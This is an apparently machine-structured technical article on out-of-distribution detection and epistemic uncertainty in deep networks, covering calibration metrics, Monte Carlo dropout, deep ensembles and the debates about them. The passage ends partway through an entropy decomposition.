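# Out-of-distribution detection and epistemic uncertainty in deep networks

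## What it means for a network not to know

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input comes from a different distribution from a model's training data. It is part of uncertainty estimation, the broader task of giving each prediction a numerical measure of its reliability. Both problems are acute for deep networks, which are many-layered functions fitted to large sets of examples, because a deep network returns an answer to any input of the right format, even one unlike its training data. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) cites the first death in a car with an assisted-driving system, in May 2016, when the perception system confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky. The paper argues that the system might have made a better decision and avoided the crash if it had assigned a high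 uncertainty to that output.

The phrase "the network does not know" covers several situations, which call for different tests and different remedies.

### Logits, softmax and temperature

A classifier trained on photographs of ten kinds of object, including cars, dogs and aeroplanes, has no output for "something else". If it is given a photograph of a bicycle, it will still choose one of the ten, perhaps car, and attach a confidence to that choice. The bicycle violates what Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) call the closed-set assumption in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which is that the inputs in use will come from the same distribution as the training data.

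That confidence arises in two steps. The last layer of the network computes one raw score for each class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the $K$ logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is 1 in ordinary use. The probabilities are all positive and add up to one, whatever the photograph shows. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), is usually taken as its confidence. With ten classes, the MSP cannot fall below 0.1.

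Suppose a three-class network produces the logits 6, 2 and 1. At temperature 1, their exponentials are about 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007. A temperature of 10 reduces the logits to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and the probabilities become 0.439, 0.294 and 0.266. The network predicts the first class both times, but its confidence falls from 98% to 44%. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that a very high temperature pushes every probability towards $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, and a temperature near zero pushes the top one towards 1, but no temperature changes which class comes first, so accuracy stays the same.

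Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so the logits −4, −8 and −9 yield exactly the same probabilities as 6, 2 and 1. A value of 0.976 therefore means that the first class fits much better than the other two, but it may still fit poorly. Even so, researchers have used the maximum softmax probability (MSP) to detect unfamiliar inputs since 2016, with some success.

### Errors, unfamiliar inputs and honest probabilities

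Three tasks go under the name of uncertainty estimation, and papers often slide from one to another. Error detection asks for a score that is high when the prediction is right and low when it is wrong. OOD detection asks for a score that separates inputs by where they came from, whether or not the prediction is right. Calibration asks that stated confidence match observed accuracy: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. In the notation of Guo and colleagues, a network with prediction $\hat{Y}$ and confidence $\hat{P}$ has perfect calibration if

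$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. If a test set holds ten classes in equal numbers, a model that assigns 10% to every class on every photograph will be right one time in ten, which exactly matches its confidence. But because its output is the same for every photograph, it doesn't separate one class from another or good predictions from bad ones. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) make the general point in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that predicting the overall class frequencies for every input is perfectly calibrated but uninformative.

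The two detection tasks can also favour different methods. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) took a vision transformer, a type of image network, pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and trained it further on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images in a hundred classes. They compared the MSP with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the network's internal representation of an input lies from those of the training classes. They scored each method by the error rate among the predictions that pass a cut-off, averaged over all cut-offs and multiplied by 1,000, so lower is better.

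When the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10, whose ten classes lie outside the network's hundred, the distance did better than the softmax, scoring 219 against 238 (lower is better). On photographs of house numbers, which were also unfamiliar, it did worse, with 470 against 456. The softmax did much better on the network's own mistakes over familiar classes, with 14.2 against 21.4. The team chose the training settings separately for each score, so part of that gap may come from differences between the classifiers.

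Jaeger and colleagues conclude that most papers present OOD detection as a way to catch a classifier's failures, but measure how well a detector separates inputs by origin. These two aims coincide when an input belongs to none of the known classes, because any class the classifier picks is wrong. They differ on familiar inputs, where the usual OOD test rewards a detector for giving a misclassified photograph a high score simply because it came from the right dataset. The objection has less force where there is no classifier, as in some industrial inspection, because the goal there is to find the odd input itself.

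### Two kinds of shift

The tasks differ in how an input departs from the training data. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to none of the classes the model was trained on. Under covariate shift, the input still belongs to a known class but differs in some other way, such as blur, a new camera or a new style. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate both with a classifier that separates apes from bears. An ape of a breed absent from the training photographs is an example of covariate shift. In medicine, a scan from another hospital's machine is another. A meerkat is an example of semantic shift, and also of near OOD, because it closely resembles the training data. A house number is far OOD because it is clearly unrelated to the task.

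The desired behaviour also differs between the two kinds of shift. Under covariate shift a correct answer exists, and Ovadia and colleagues would like uncertainty to rise as accuracy falls. Under semantic shift no answer is correct, so the network should report high uncertainty or abstain, either by declining to answer or by passing the case to a person. Covariate shift also makes it hard to decide whether an input is out-of-distribution. A slightly blurred image of an ape differs from the training data, but if the network labels it correctly, a detector that rejects it discards a good prediction. Much of the OOD literature avoids this difficulty by testing only on semantic shift.

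Related fields study versions of the same problem under other names. In Salehi and colleagues' classification, open-set recognition withholds some classes of a dataset during training and later tests whether the model detects them, while novelty detection treats the whole training set as a single normal class. Anomaly detection also allows for a few abnormal examples hidden in the training data.

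### Noise and ignorance

A second distinction concerns the source of the uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, so more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more training data could fix. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two examples. Before a fair coin is tossed, heads and tails each have a probability of one half, and studying the coin further will not improve the forecast. Someone who knows no Swahili may also give each answer one half when asked whether "kichwa" means "head" or "tail", but can resolve that uncertainty by checking a dictionary.

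Kendall and Gal give the example of a computer vision network that estimates distance from a photograph. A featureless wall contains few cues to depth, so the estimate has aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however many walls are in the training set. The ten-class network's uncertainty about the bicycle is epistemic, because its training data contained no bicycles. Kendall and Gal therefore argue that measuring aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs from outside the training data.

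A single softmax output cannot separate the two sources. The usual remedy is to consider several models that all fit the training data and to compare their predictions. Write $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$ for the entropy of a prediction, a measure of its spread in bits, and $\bar{p}$ for the average prediction over the plausible models $\theta$. Then

$$H(\bar{p}) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\, H(p_\theta) + I(y; \theta)$$

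The total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' average prediction, and it has two parts. The average entropy of the individual models counts as aleatoric, and the mutual information $I(y;\theta)$, which is large when the models disagree, counts as epistemic. For example, if two equally plausible models both answer 50–50 between two classes, the total is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one model instead gives the first class 100% and the other gives it 0%, the average is still 50–50 and the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic.

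Distinguishing epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty helps a system decide what to do next if it can wait, refuse or gather information. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the distinction may be of no use to a system that must decide at once. If the uncertainty is epistemic, it is worth labelling more examples of the difficult kind. If it is aleatoric, ten thousand more photographs of blank walls would not help, and the choice is to accept the error rate or measure something new. A second camera angle or a laser rangefinder might reveal the depth of the wall, so uncertainty is "irreducible" only relative to a given set of measurements. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes that overlap on one feature but separate cleanly once a second is added.

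*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) uses a small example to show a further problem with the word "reducible". Inputs are of two types, 0 and 1. Every training example is of type 0, and its label is a coin flip. The label of type 1 equals a hidden bit, and the training examples contain no information about it. A model predicting the label of type 1 has one bit of uncertainty, all of it epistemic by the formula above. A million more examples from the same source would not reduce that uncertainty, but one labelled example of type 1 would remove it.

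The bicycle case is much the same, because more photographs of the ten known classes do not supply the missing class. Including a few examples of the missing type does not help much either. Young shows, for a noisy version of the construction, that if a fraction $\eta$ of the training examples is of type 1, training on $n$ examples gives almost no benefit unless $\eta$ is at least about $1/n$. A defender of the textbook definition can reply that "reducible" always meant reducible by some data. But anyone who defends the definition this way must give up the common practice of treating more of the same data as the cure.

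Critics have also attacked the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" themselves. *Position* (2025), which calls for reassessing uncertainty quantification, considers the case in which only two opposed and fully confident models remain. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if measured as disagreement, but close to zero if measured by how many models remain plausible, since the data have eliminated all but two. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) objects that researchers use the two words for many more than two concepts.

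The practical evidence is also discouraging. Jaeger and colleagues computed both parts of the decomposition for the same networks and expected mutual information, the epistemic part, to do better on new classes, but it did not. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the epistemic part scored 453 and the aleatoric part 429 on their measure, where lower is better. The distinction between the two is a sound guide to what one would like to know, but a much less reliable description of what the usual estimates measure.

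### How researchers keep score

Four measures recur throughout the literature, two for ranking and two for probabilities. For ranking, let $s$ be a score that should be higher for familiar inputs, and take $n$ in-distribution inputs $x_i$ and $m$ OOD inputs $x'_j$. The AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random in-distribution input scores above a random OOD one, with ties counted as half:

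$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{nm} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \left( \mathbf{1}\{s(x_i) > s(x'_j)\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbf{1}\{s(x_i) = s(x'_j)\} \right)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%. The same formula measures error detection when correct and wrong predictions replace the two groups.

FPR95 looks at one working threshold. Choose $\tau$ so that 95% of in-distribution inputs score at least $\tau$, and count the share of OOD inputs that get through:

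$$\text{FPR95} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{s(x'_j) \ge \tau\}$$

Detectors with the same AUROC can have very different FPR95s. If a tenth of the OOD inputs score above every familiar input and the rest score below them all, the AUROC is 90% and the FPR95 is 10%. If instead a tenth of the familiar inputs score below every OOD input and the rest score above them all, the AUROC is still 90%, but the FPR95 is 100%, because a threshold low enough to admit 95% of the familiar inputs also admits every OOD input.

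For calibration, the standard measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ predictions into $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

Using 15 bins, Guo and colleagues found an ECE of 16.5% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number fitted on held-out data, reduced it to 1.3% without changing any predicted class. But ECE depends on the choice of bins, and a useless model that always returns the class frequencies has an ECE of zero.

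The Brier score closes that loophole. It is the squared error of the predicted probabilities $p_{i,k}$ against the true label, where $y_{i,k}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_{i,k} - y_{i,k})^2$$

Lower scores are better, and only the true probabilities give the lowest average score. Some papers, including Ovadia et al., also divide by the number of classes, so values from different papers may be on different scales.

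A small invented example brings the measures together. A network that separates cats from dogs receives four ordinary photographs and four of other things.

| Photograph | Origin | Confidence | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | in-distribution | 0.99 | correct |
| B | in-distribution | 0.98 | wrong |
| C | in-distribution | 0.97 | wrong |
| D | in-distribution | 0.96 | correct |
| E, F, G, H | OOD | 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92 | no correct answer exists |

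The confidence works perfectly as an OOD detector here. Every familiar photograph scores above every unfamiliar one, so the AUROC is 100%, and a threshold of 0.96 admits all the cats and dogs and nothing else, so FPR95 is 0%. But the confidence is a poor estimate of the probability that a prediction is correct. On the four familiar photographs, the mean confidence is 0.975 and the accuracy is 0.5. With ten bins of equal width, all four fall into the top bin, so the ECE is 0.475. Their Brier score is 0.95, which is worse than the 0.5 obtained by answering 50–50 every time. The confidence also detects errors no better than chance. There are four ways to pair a correct prediction with a wrong one, and the correct one has the higher confidence in two of them, so the AUROC for error detection is 50%.

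Dividing the logits by 20 corrects most of the miscalibration. The four confidences drop to between 0.54 and 0.56 and the ECE to about 0.05, while the order of the eight photographs does not change. (With more than two classes, changing the temperature can also change the order.) Whether ranking or calibration matters depends on the use. Jaeger and colleagues argue that a system which only filters out doubtful cases needs a good ranking and a cut-off chosen on validation data, but not calibration. A doctor who reads "90%" on a screen needs calibration, so that about 90% of the predictions shown with that number are correct.

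### Older roots

These ideas predate deep learning. C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition introduced the reject option, which lets a classifier leave doubtful inputs undecided, and Christopher Bishop wrote on novelty detection for neural networks in 1994. John Denker and Yann LeCun in 1990 and David MacKay in 1992 helped found Bayesian neural networks, which replace each fixed weight with a probability distribution so that the spread of the predictions reflects what remains uncertain given the data. As Kendall and Gal put it, these networks are easy to formulate but difficult to compute with, because no exact formula exists for the distribution over the weights given the data.

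## Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, 2015 to 2017

Bayesian methods require a lot of computation, so researchers looked for substitutes that require less, and two became standard. Monte Carlo dropout runs one trained network many times, switching off random units each time, and estimates uncertainty from the spread of the outputs. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random initial weights and averages their predictions.

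### The average over all plausible networks

Training normally ends with a single setting of the weights, although many other settings would fit the same examples about as well. A Bayesian treatment keeps all of them. It starts from a prior $p(\omega)$, which is a distribution over the weights $\omega$ before any data arrive. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior $p(\omega \mid D)$, which favours weights that explain the training data $D$. The prediction for a new input $x$ is the average over every setting, weighted by its posterior probability:

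$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid D)\, d\omega$$

The average is as confident as the individual predictions when all the plausible settings agree, and it spreads probability across more classes when they disagree, as they should about the bicycle in the earlier example.

Computing the probability of any one setting of a network's weights with Bayes' rule requires a sum over all possible settings, and there are too many to add up. Even if each weight could take only two values, a network with 1,000 weights would have $2^{1000}$ settings, or about $10^{301}$, and practical networks have millions of weights. Sampling methods avoid the full sum by visiting probable settings more often than improbable ones, but they are very slow on large networks.

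### Leaving dropout switched on

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. At each training step, every unit in certain layers switches off with a fixed probability, the dropout rate, so no unit can depend too heavily on another. After training, all the units normally stay on, with the weights scaled to compensate, and the network gives a single answer.

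Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that a network trained this way already contains an approximate posterior. Their argument rests on variational inference, which replaces the intractable posterior with a simpler distribution $q(\omega)$ and adjusts it to be as close as possible. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Minimising the divergence from the posterior is equivalent to minimising

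$$-\int q(\omega) \log p(D \mid \omega)\, d\omega \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big)$$

Neither term contains the posterior, which makes the method workable. The first term is small when weights drawn from $q$ explain the data well, and the second is small when $q$ is close to the prior.

For dropout, a draw from $q$ takes the learned weight matrix $M_i$ of each layer and sets random columns to zero:

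$$W_i = M_i \cdot \mathrm{diag}(z_i), \qquad z_{ij} = 1 \text{ if unit } j \text{ stays on, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Estimating the first term with one random draw of zeros and ones (a "mask") per training example gives the ordinary dropout training loss. The second term is approximately a multiple of the sum of the squared weights, which is the weight-decay penalty many practitioners already use. Given that approximation, ordinary training with dropout and weight decay also performs variational inference. The posterior it approximates is that of a deep Gaussian process, a layered version of a statistical model that assigns probabilities to whole functions.

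Training does not change at all. For a new input $x^*$, the user runs the network $T$ times with a fresh mask each time and collects the outputs $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_T$. For a network that predicts a single number, the mean and variance of the prediction are

$$\bar{y} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat{y}_t, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(y^*) \approx \frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat{y}_t^2 - \bar{y}^2$$

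The term $1/\tau$ is the variance of the noise in the data, which this version of the method assumes is the same for every input. The rest of the predictive variance comes from the spread between passes. If five passes return 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 and 2.6, the mean is 2.2 and the spread adds 0.08 to the variance. With a noise term of 0.05, the total variance is 0.13 and the standard deviation is about 0.36. A classifier works the same way, except that the user averages the softmax probabilities. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw their graphs, but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate.

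### Carbon dioxide, a rotated digit and ten regression tasks

The first demonstration used about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on the earlier part of the record and used them to predict values well beyond it. None of the networks reproduced the seasonal cycle. Far from the data, a network with standard dropout confidently predicted a value that made no sense. With Monte Carlo dropout, the same network was just as wrong, but its predictions varied enough between passes to indicate that they were unreliable.

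That result held for networks with ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and set negative ones to zero. With tanh units, whose output levels off, the spread remained bounded however far the input moved from the data. Gal and Ghahramani expected this difference because the two kinds of unit correspond to different Gaussian processes. The choice of unit, usually made for other reasons, therefore determines how uncertain the network becomes on unfamiliar inputs.

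The second demonstration used a small image classifier trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The test images were twelve progressively rotated versions of a "1", a covariate shift because the digit remains a 1. The network labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. Over 100 passes with a dropout rate of 0.5 before the last layer, the logits for the competing classes overlapped on the middle images, and the softmax probability of a single class could range from nearly 0 to nearly 1. A single pass might have returned "5" with high confidence. Gal and Ghahramani suggest that a system should ask a person to label such an image. The example shows that the spread across passes can indicate uncertainty that is not visible in a single softmax output, but one rotated digit is not enough to establish how often this happens.

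The broader comparison tested dropout against two earlier approximations to Bayesian networks on ten regression datasets. It scored each method by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that a model assigned to the true value, where higher is better. Dropout had the best average score on all ten. On Boston house prices it scored −2.46, against −2.57 for probabilistic backpropagation and −2.90 for an older variational method. The same network with a dropout rate of zero scored −2.59, so dropout contributed to the result. However, the tests used random splits of each dataset, so they measured how well the method described its errors on data from the same distribution as the training data.

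### More data, the same spread

An agent can use uncertainty to decide what to try next. Gal and Ghahramani trained a simulated agent to collect rewards in a two-dimensional world. It acted on one random dropout pass at a time, so it explored more where the passes disagreed. After an initial period of random moves, it passed an average reward of 1 within 25 batches of training, while an agent that explored by making occasional random moves took 175.

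Exploration works only if uncertainty falls as experience accumulates, and Ian Osband objected in 2016 that the spread of predictions from dropout at a fixed rate need not fall. For example, take a network with one weight $w$ and one unit, which dropout leaves on 90% of the time. The output is $w$ when the unit is on and 0 otherwise. If every training label is exactly 1, the average squared error is $0.9(w-1)^2 + 0.1$, which is smallest at $w = 1$. The trained network therefore returns 1 on 90% of passes and 0 on the rest, a standard deviation of 0.3 regardless of the number of training examples. The standard deviation of a Bayesian posterior for a quantity like this would shrink roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples.

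Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved more generally that copying a dataset many times changes neither the weights that minimise the average dropout loss nor the spread. An agent relying on dropout is therefore as uncertain after a thousand identical observations as after one. Osband et al. call the lemma "somewhat contrived" but trace it to a real defect in dropout, whose rate does not depend on the data. The proof holds weight decay constant, whereas in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation it should fall in proportion to $1/N$ for $N$ training points. Correcting that would not make the one-weight network's spread shrink, because that network has no weight decay.

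Supporters of the method had two replies. The first was that a large network can offset the dropout rate by adjusting its weights. In the carbon dioxide experiment, tanh networks with rates of 0.1 and 0.2 began training with different spreads but ended with nearly identical ones. The second was to optimise the rate instead of fixing it. Gal's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), included a procedure for this, and *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) developed a practical version.

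Gal and colleagues concede the main point. With a fixed rate, a network can reduce its spread only by shrinking its weights, and it cannot shrink them to zero and still explain the data. They call this a degeneracy. Their method learns the rate during training along with the weights. Because training relies on small continuous changes, they replace each on–off switch with a value between 0 and 1 that usually lies close to one end. The KL term for each layer, with dropout rate $p$ and $K$ units, then becomes approximately

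$$\frac{l^2(1-p)}{2}\,\|M\|^2 - K\,H(p)$$

where $l$ is a constant from the prior and $H(p)$ is the entropy of the switch. The entropy is greatest at $p = 0.5$ and pulls the rate towards that value. The training objective divides the KL term by the number of examples, so its pull weakens as data accumulate, and the need to fit the data pushes the rate down.

They tested the method on points scattered around a straight line with a known noise level of 1. As the dataset grew from 10 points to 10,000, the spread fell and the estimate of the noise approached 1. The learned dropout rates started near 0.5 in most layers and fell to between 0.2 and 0.4, while the input layer's rate stayed close to zero throughout. On MNIST the accuracy was 98.6%, the same as with rates set by hand. Osband and colleagues accept that learning the rate improves the approximation but point out that it has no guarantee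 of how quickly the error shrinks.

Many users still fix the dropout rate. The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) treats it as a value for the user to choose. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) tried a grid of settings and chose 12.5% because the classifier was most accurate there. A rate chosen for accuracy may not produce a spread of predictions of the right size.

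### Whether dropout is Bayesian at all

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, object to the theory itself and call the approximate posterior $q$ "essentially non-Bayesian". If a network has $P$ weights that can each drop out, $q$ consists of at most $2^P$ isolated points, each a copy of the same learned weights with some set to zero. The true weights will almost never be among them. In a regression problem with ten weights and a known answer, none of the 1,024 combinations matched the true model, so dropout assigned it zero probability. The divergence of $q$ from the exact posterior was infinite, compared with 0.8 to 4.2 for approximations built from Gaussians.

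Dropout assigns zero probability to the true weights, but this is less damaging than it sounds, because any finite sample of weights, even one drawn from the exact posterior, would also miss them. A more serious problem is that dropout produces all its sets of weights by deleting components of a single learned vector, so their arrangement reflects the design of dropout and not what the data leave undecided. Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest interpreting dropout instead as adding a prior belief that many weights are zero and never updating that belief from the data.

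Supporters can reply that users care about predictions and that a crude distribution over weights may still produce good ones. That defence depends on the spread of the predictions growing where data are scarce. Foong (2019) and three co-authors proved that, in simple cases, a ReLU network with one hidden layer cannot both fit two separate clusters of data confidently and become less certain between them under Monte Carlo dropout. The proof does not cover the carbon dioxide networks, which had four or five hidden layers.

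Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, found the same weakness in networks with two hidden layers. They fitted a wavy curve to 15, 50 or 150 noisy points, leaving a gap in the middle of the range. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian network with sampled weights became less certain inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the spread from Monte Carlo dropout stayed almost constant across the range. In a two-dimensional version, the dropout network made large errors inside a hole in the training data but was no more uncertain there.

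Those networks had 32 units per layer in the one-dimensional tests and a fixed dropout rate of 15%, so the results do not contradict the carbon dioxide experiment, where much larger networks did become less certain. Djupskås and colleagues say that rejecting the method outright would take more experiments. But together, the two findings mean that a user cannot assume the spread will widen on unfamiliar inputs and has to check it for each network.

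### Five networks instead of one

Djupskås and colleagues also combined dropout networks trained from different random starts, and the combined uncertainty did widen in the gap. Nine years earlier, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) at DeepMind had proposed an ensemble of fully separate networks based on such starts, in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They observed that dropout can itself be seen as an ensemble whose members share weights. They found this interpretation more plausible than the Bayesian one when the dropout rate is not tuned to the data, because a posterior has to depend on the data.

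The recipe begins with the training loss, which should be a proper scoring rule, meaning that no forecast scores better on average than the true probabilities. The usual classification loss (cross-entropy) already qualifies, and so does the Brier score. The squared error commonly used for regression says nothing about uncertainty, so each network instead outputs both a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, and training minimises

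$$\frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y - \mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}$$

When errors are large, the network can reduce the second term by predicting a large variance, but this increases the first term. The loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the average squared error.

An optional step is adversarial training. For each training input, the method computes the direction in which a small change would increase the loss most, moves the input slightly that way, and trains on the altered copy with the original label:

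$$x' = x + \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $\theta$ is the network's weights, and $\epsilon$ is 1% of the input range. The purpose is to make predictions change smoothly around the training examples.

The method then trains $M$ networks, five by default, each from its own random weights and with the examples in its own random order. Every network sees the whole dataset. An older technique, bagging, gives each member a random resample, but such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and bagging made the results worse in Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' experiments. For classification, the ensemble's prediction is the plain average of the members' probabilities. For regression, its mean and variance are

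$$\mu_* = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mu_m, \qquad \sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma_m^2 + \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mu_m^2 - \mu_*^2\right)$$

The first part of the variance is the noise the members estimate, which can vary by input. The part in brackets measures how much their predictions differ.

On the same ten regression datasets, the ensembles had a better average log-likelihood than Monte Carlo dropout on all except concrete strength and wine quality. Some gaps were large, such as on the building energy efficiency dataset, where the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 1.38 for the ensemble and 1.99 for dropout. But the ensembles' point predictions were worse on eight of the ten datasets. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute this to a training loss that favors accurate probabilities over small prediction errors.

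Part of the ensembles' advantage over dropout in this comparison may come from the noise model rather than from using several networks. Each ensemble member learned a separate noise level for every input, while the dropout networks used one constant for the whole dataset. The published table also reprints uncorrected error margins for dropout, which were 4.5 times too large. Gal and Ghahramani corrected them in October 2016.

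The ImageNet results show the effect of the number of networks more directly, because only that number changes from row to row. They don't include a comparison with dropout.

| Networks in the ensemble | Top-choice error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

An ensemble of five networks gives most of the gain, but it takes five times as much compute to train and five times as much storage as a single network. Monte Carlo dropout trains and stores only one network, so the only extra compute it needs is for the additional forward passes at prediction time.

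### Tests on unknown classes

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tested semantic shift. They trained networks on MNIST digits and then showed them NotMNIST images, which are the same size but show letters. Ideally, the predictions would be spread almost evenly over the ten digits, with an entropy close to the maximum of $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits.

Both methods correctly gave low entropy on digits. On letters, the ensemble's entropy rose quickly as it gained members, while Monte Carlo dropout improved much less with extra passes and still classified some letters as digits with near certainty. The ensemble members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. This mistake is reasonable, but it shows a limit of the method, because networks that have learned the same features will make the same errors on inputs that share them.

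The pattern was similar for networks trained on photographs of house numbers and tested on the objects in CIFAR-10, where dropout was again overconfident. Another test used networks trained only on the dogs in ImageNet and evaluated them on its other classes, which is harder because the images come from the same collection. Uncertainty on the unknown classes again improved as the ensemble grew.

Another test scored only predictions above a confidence threshold, as a working system might. The inputs mixed digits and letters, and every prediction on a letter counted as an error. With dropout, accuracy remained low even among the most confident predictions, because confident mistakes on letters passed the threshold. The ensembles were much more robust. Dropout failed on both digits against letters and house numbers against objects, although these are fairly easy cases of far OOD. Ovadia and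 colleagues' 2019 comparison under dataset shift also favoured ensembles.

### Why random starts disagree

The members of an ensemble are trained on the same data and minimise the same loss, but they can still differ in a useful way because the loss of a deep network has many separate low regions, and the starting point determines which one training reaches. The training examples determine each network's outputs on those examples but do little to constrain its outputs elsewhere. Five networks can therefore agree closely on familiar inputs and diverge on unfamiliar ones, as the combined networks of Djupskås and colleagues did in the gap.

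In *Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective* (2019), Stanislav Fort, Huiyi Hu and Balaji Lakshminarayanan counted how often pairs of networks predicted different classes for the same input. At comparable accuracy, networks trained from separate random starts disagreed far more than variants sampled around one trained network, including variants made by dropout. This suggests that dropout samples networks near one solution, while an ensemble collects several distinct solutions. The explanation assumes independent starts, which networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model do not have.

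Random initialization does not guarantee that ensemble members will disagree, however. Osband and colleagues describe an agent that has never received a reward. Every member of its ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in places the agent has never visited, where disagreement would be most useful. They therefore add a different fixed random function to each member's network and train the network so that the sum fits the data. The sums agree at the training points, but elsewhere the random functions make the members' predictions differ. For linear models with normally distributed noise, this procedure produces exact samples from the Bayesian posterior.

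Researchers disagree about whether ensembles count as Bayesian. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues present theirs as a non-Bayesian alternative. They argue that Bayesian averaging assumes one model in the family is correct and shifts weight to that model as evidence accumulates, whereas an ensemble always weights its members equally. If no model in the family is correct, a permanent combination may predict better than any single member. They add that even exact Bayesian averaging is not guaranteed to cope with dataset shift when its assumptions are wrong.

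Andrew Gordon Wilson and Pavel Izmailov took the opposite view in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020). They define the Bayesian approach by its goal of computing an integral over weights, and count an ensemble as a rough way to do so. A few networks from different low-loss regions may approximate the integral better than thousands of samples from one region, since nearby networks make almost identical predictions. The two sides disagree less about how ensembles behave than about whether a method is Bayesian because of its derivation or because it approximates the integral well. By the second criterion, a plain ensemble does fairly well in practice, but it has no explicit prior and doesn't weight its members by the evidence for each.

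### Splitting the entropy

Both methods return a set of predictions for each input, and most users then divide the total uncertainty into the two parts introduced earlier. The derivation is short. Let $p_{mk}$ be the probability that member $m$ gives class $k$, and $\bar{p}_k$ the average over the $M$ members. The entropy of the average prediction is

$$H(\bar{p}) = -\sum_k \bar{p}_k \log_2 \bar{p}_k = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p_{mk} \log_2 \bar{p}_k$$

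Since $\log_2 \bar{p}_k = \log_2 p_{mk} - \log_2 (p_{mk}/\bar{p}_k)$, this separates into

$$H(\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar{p})}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

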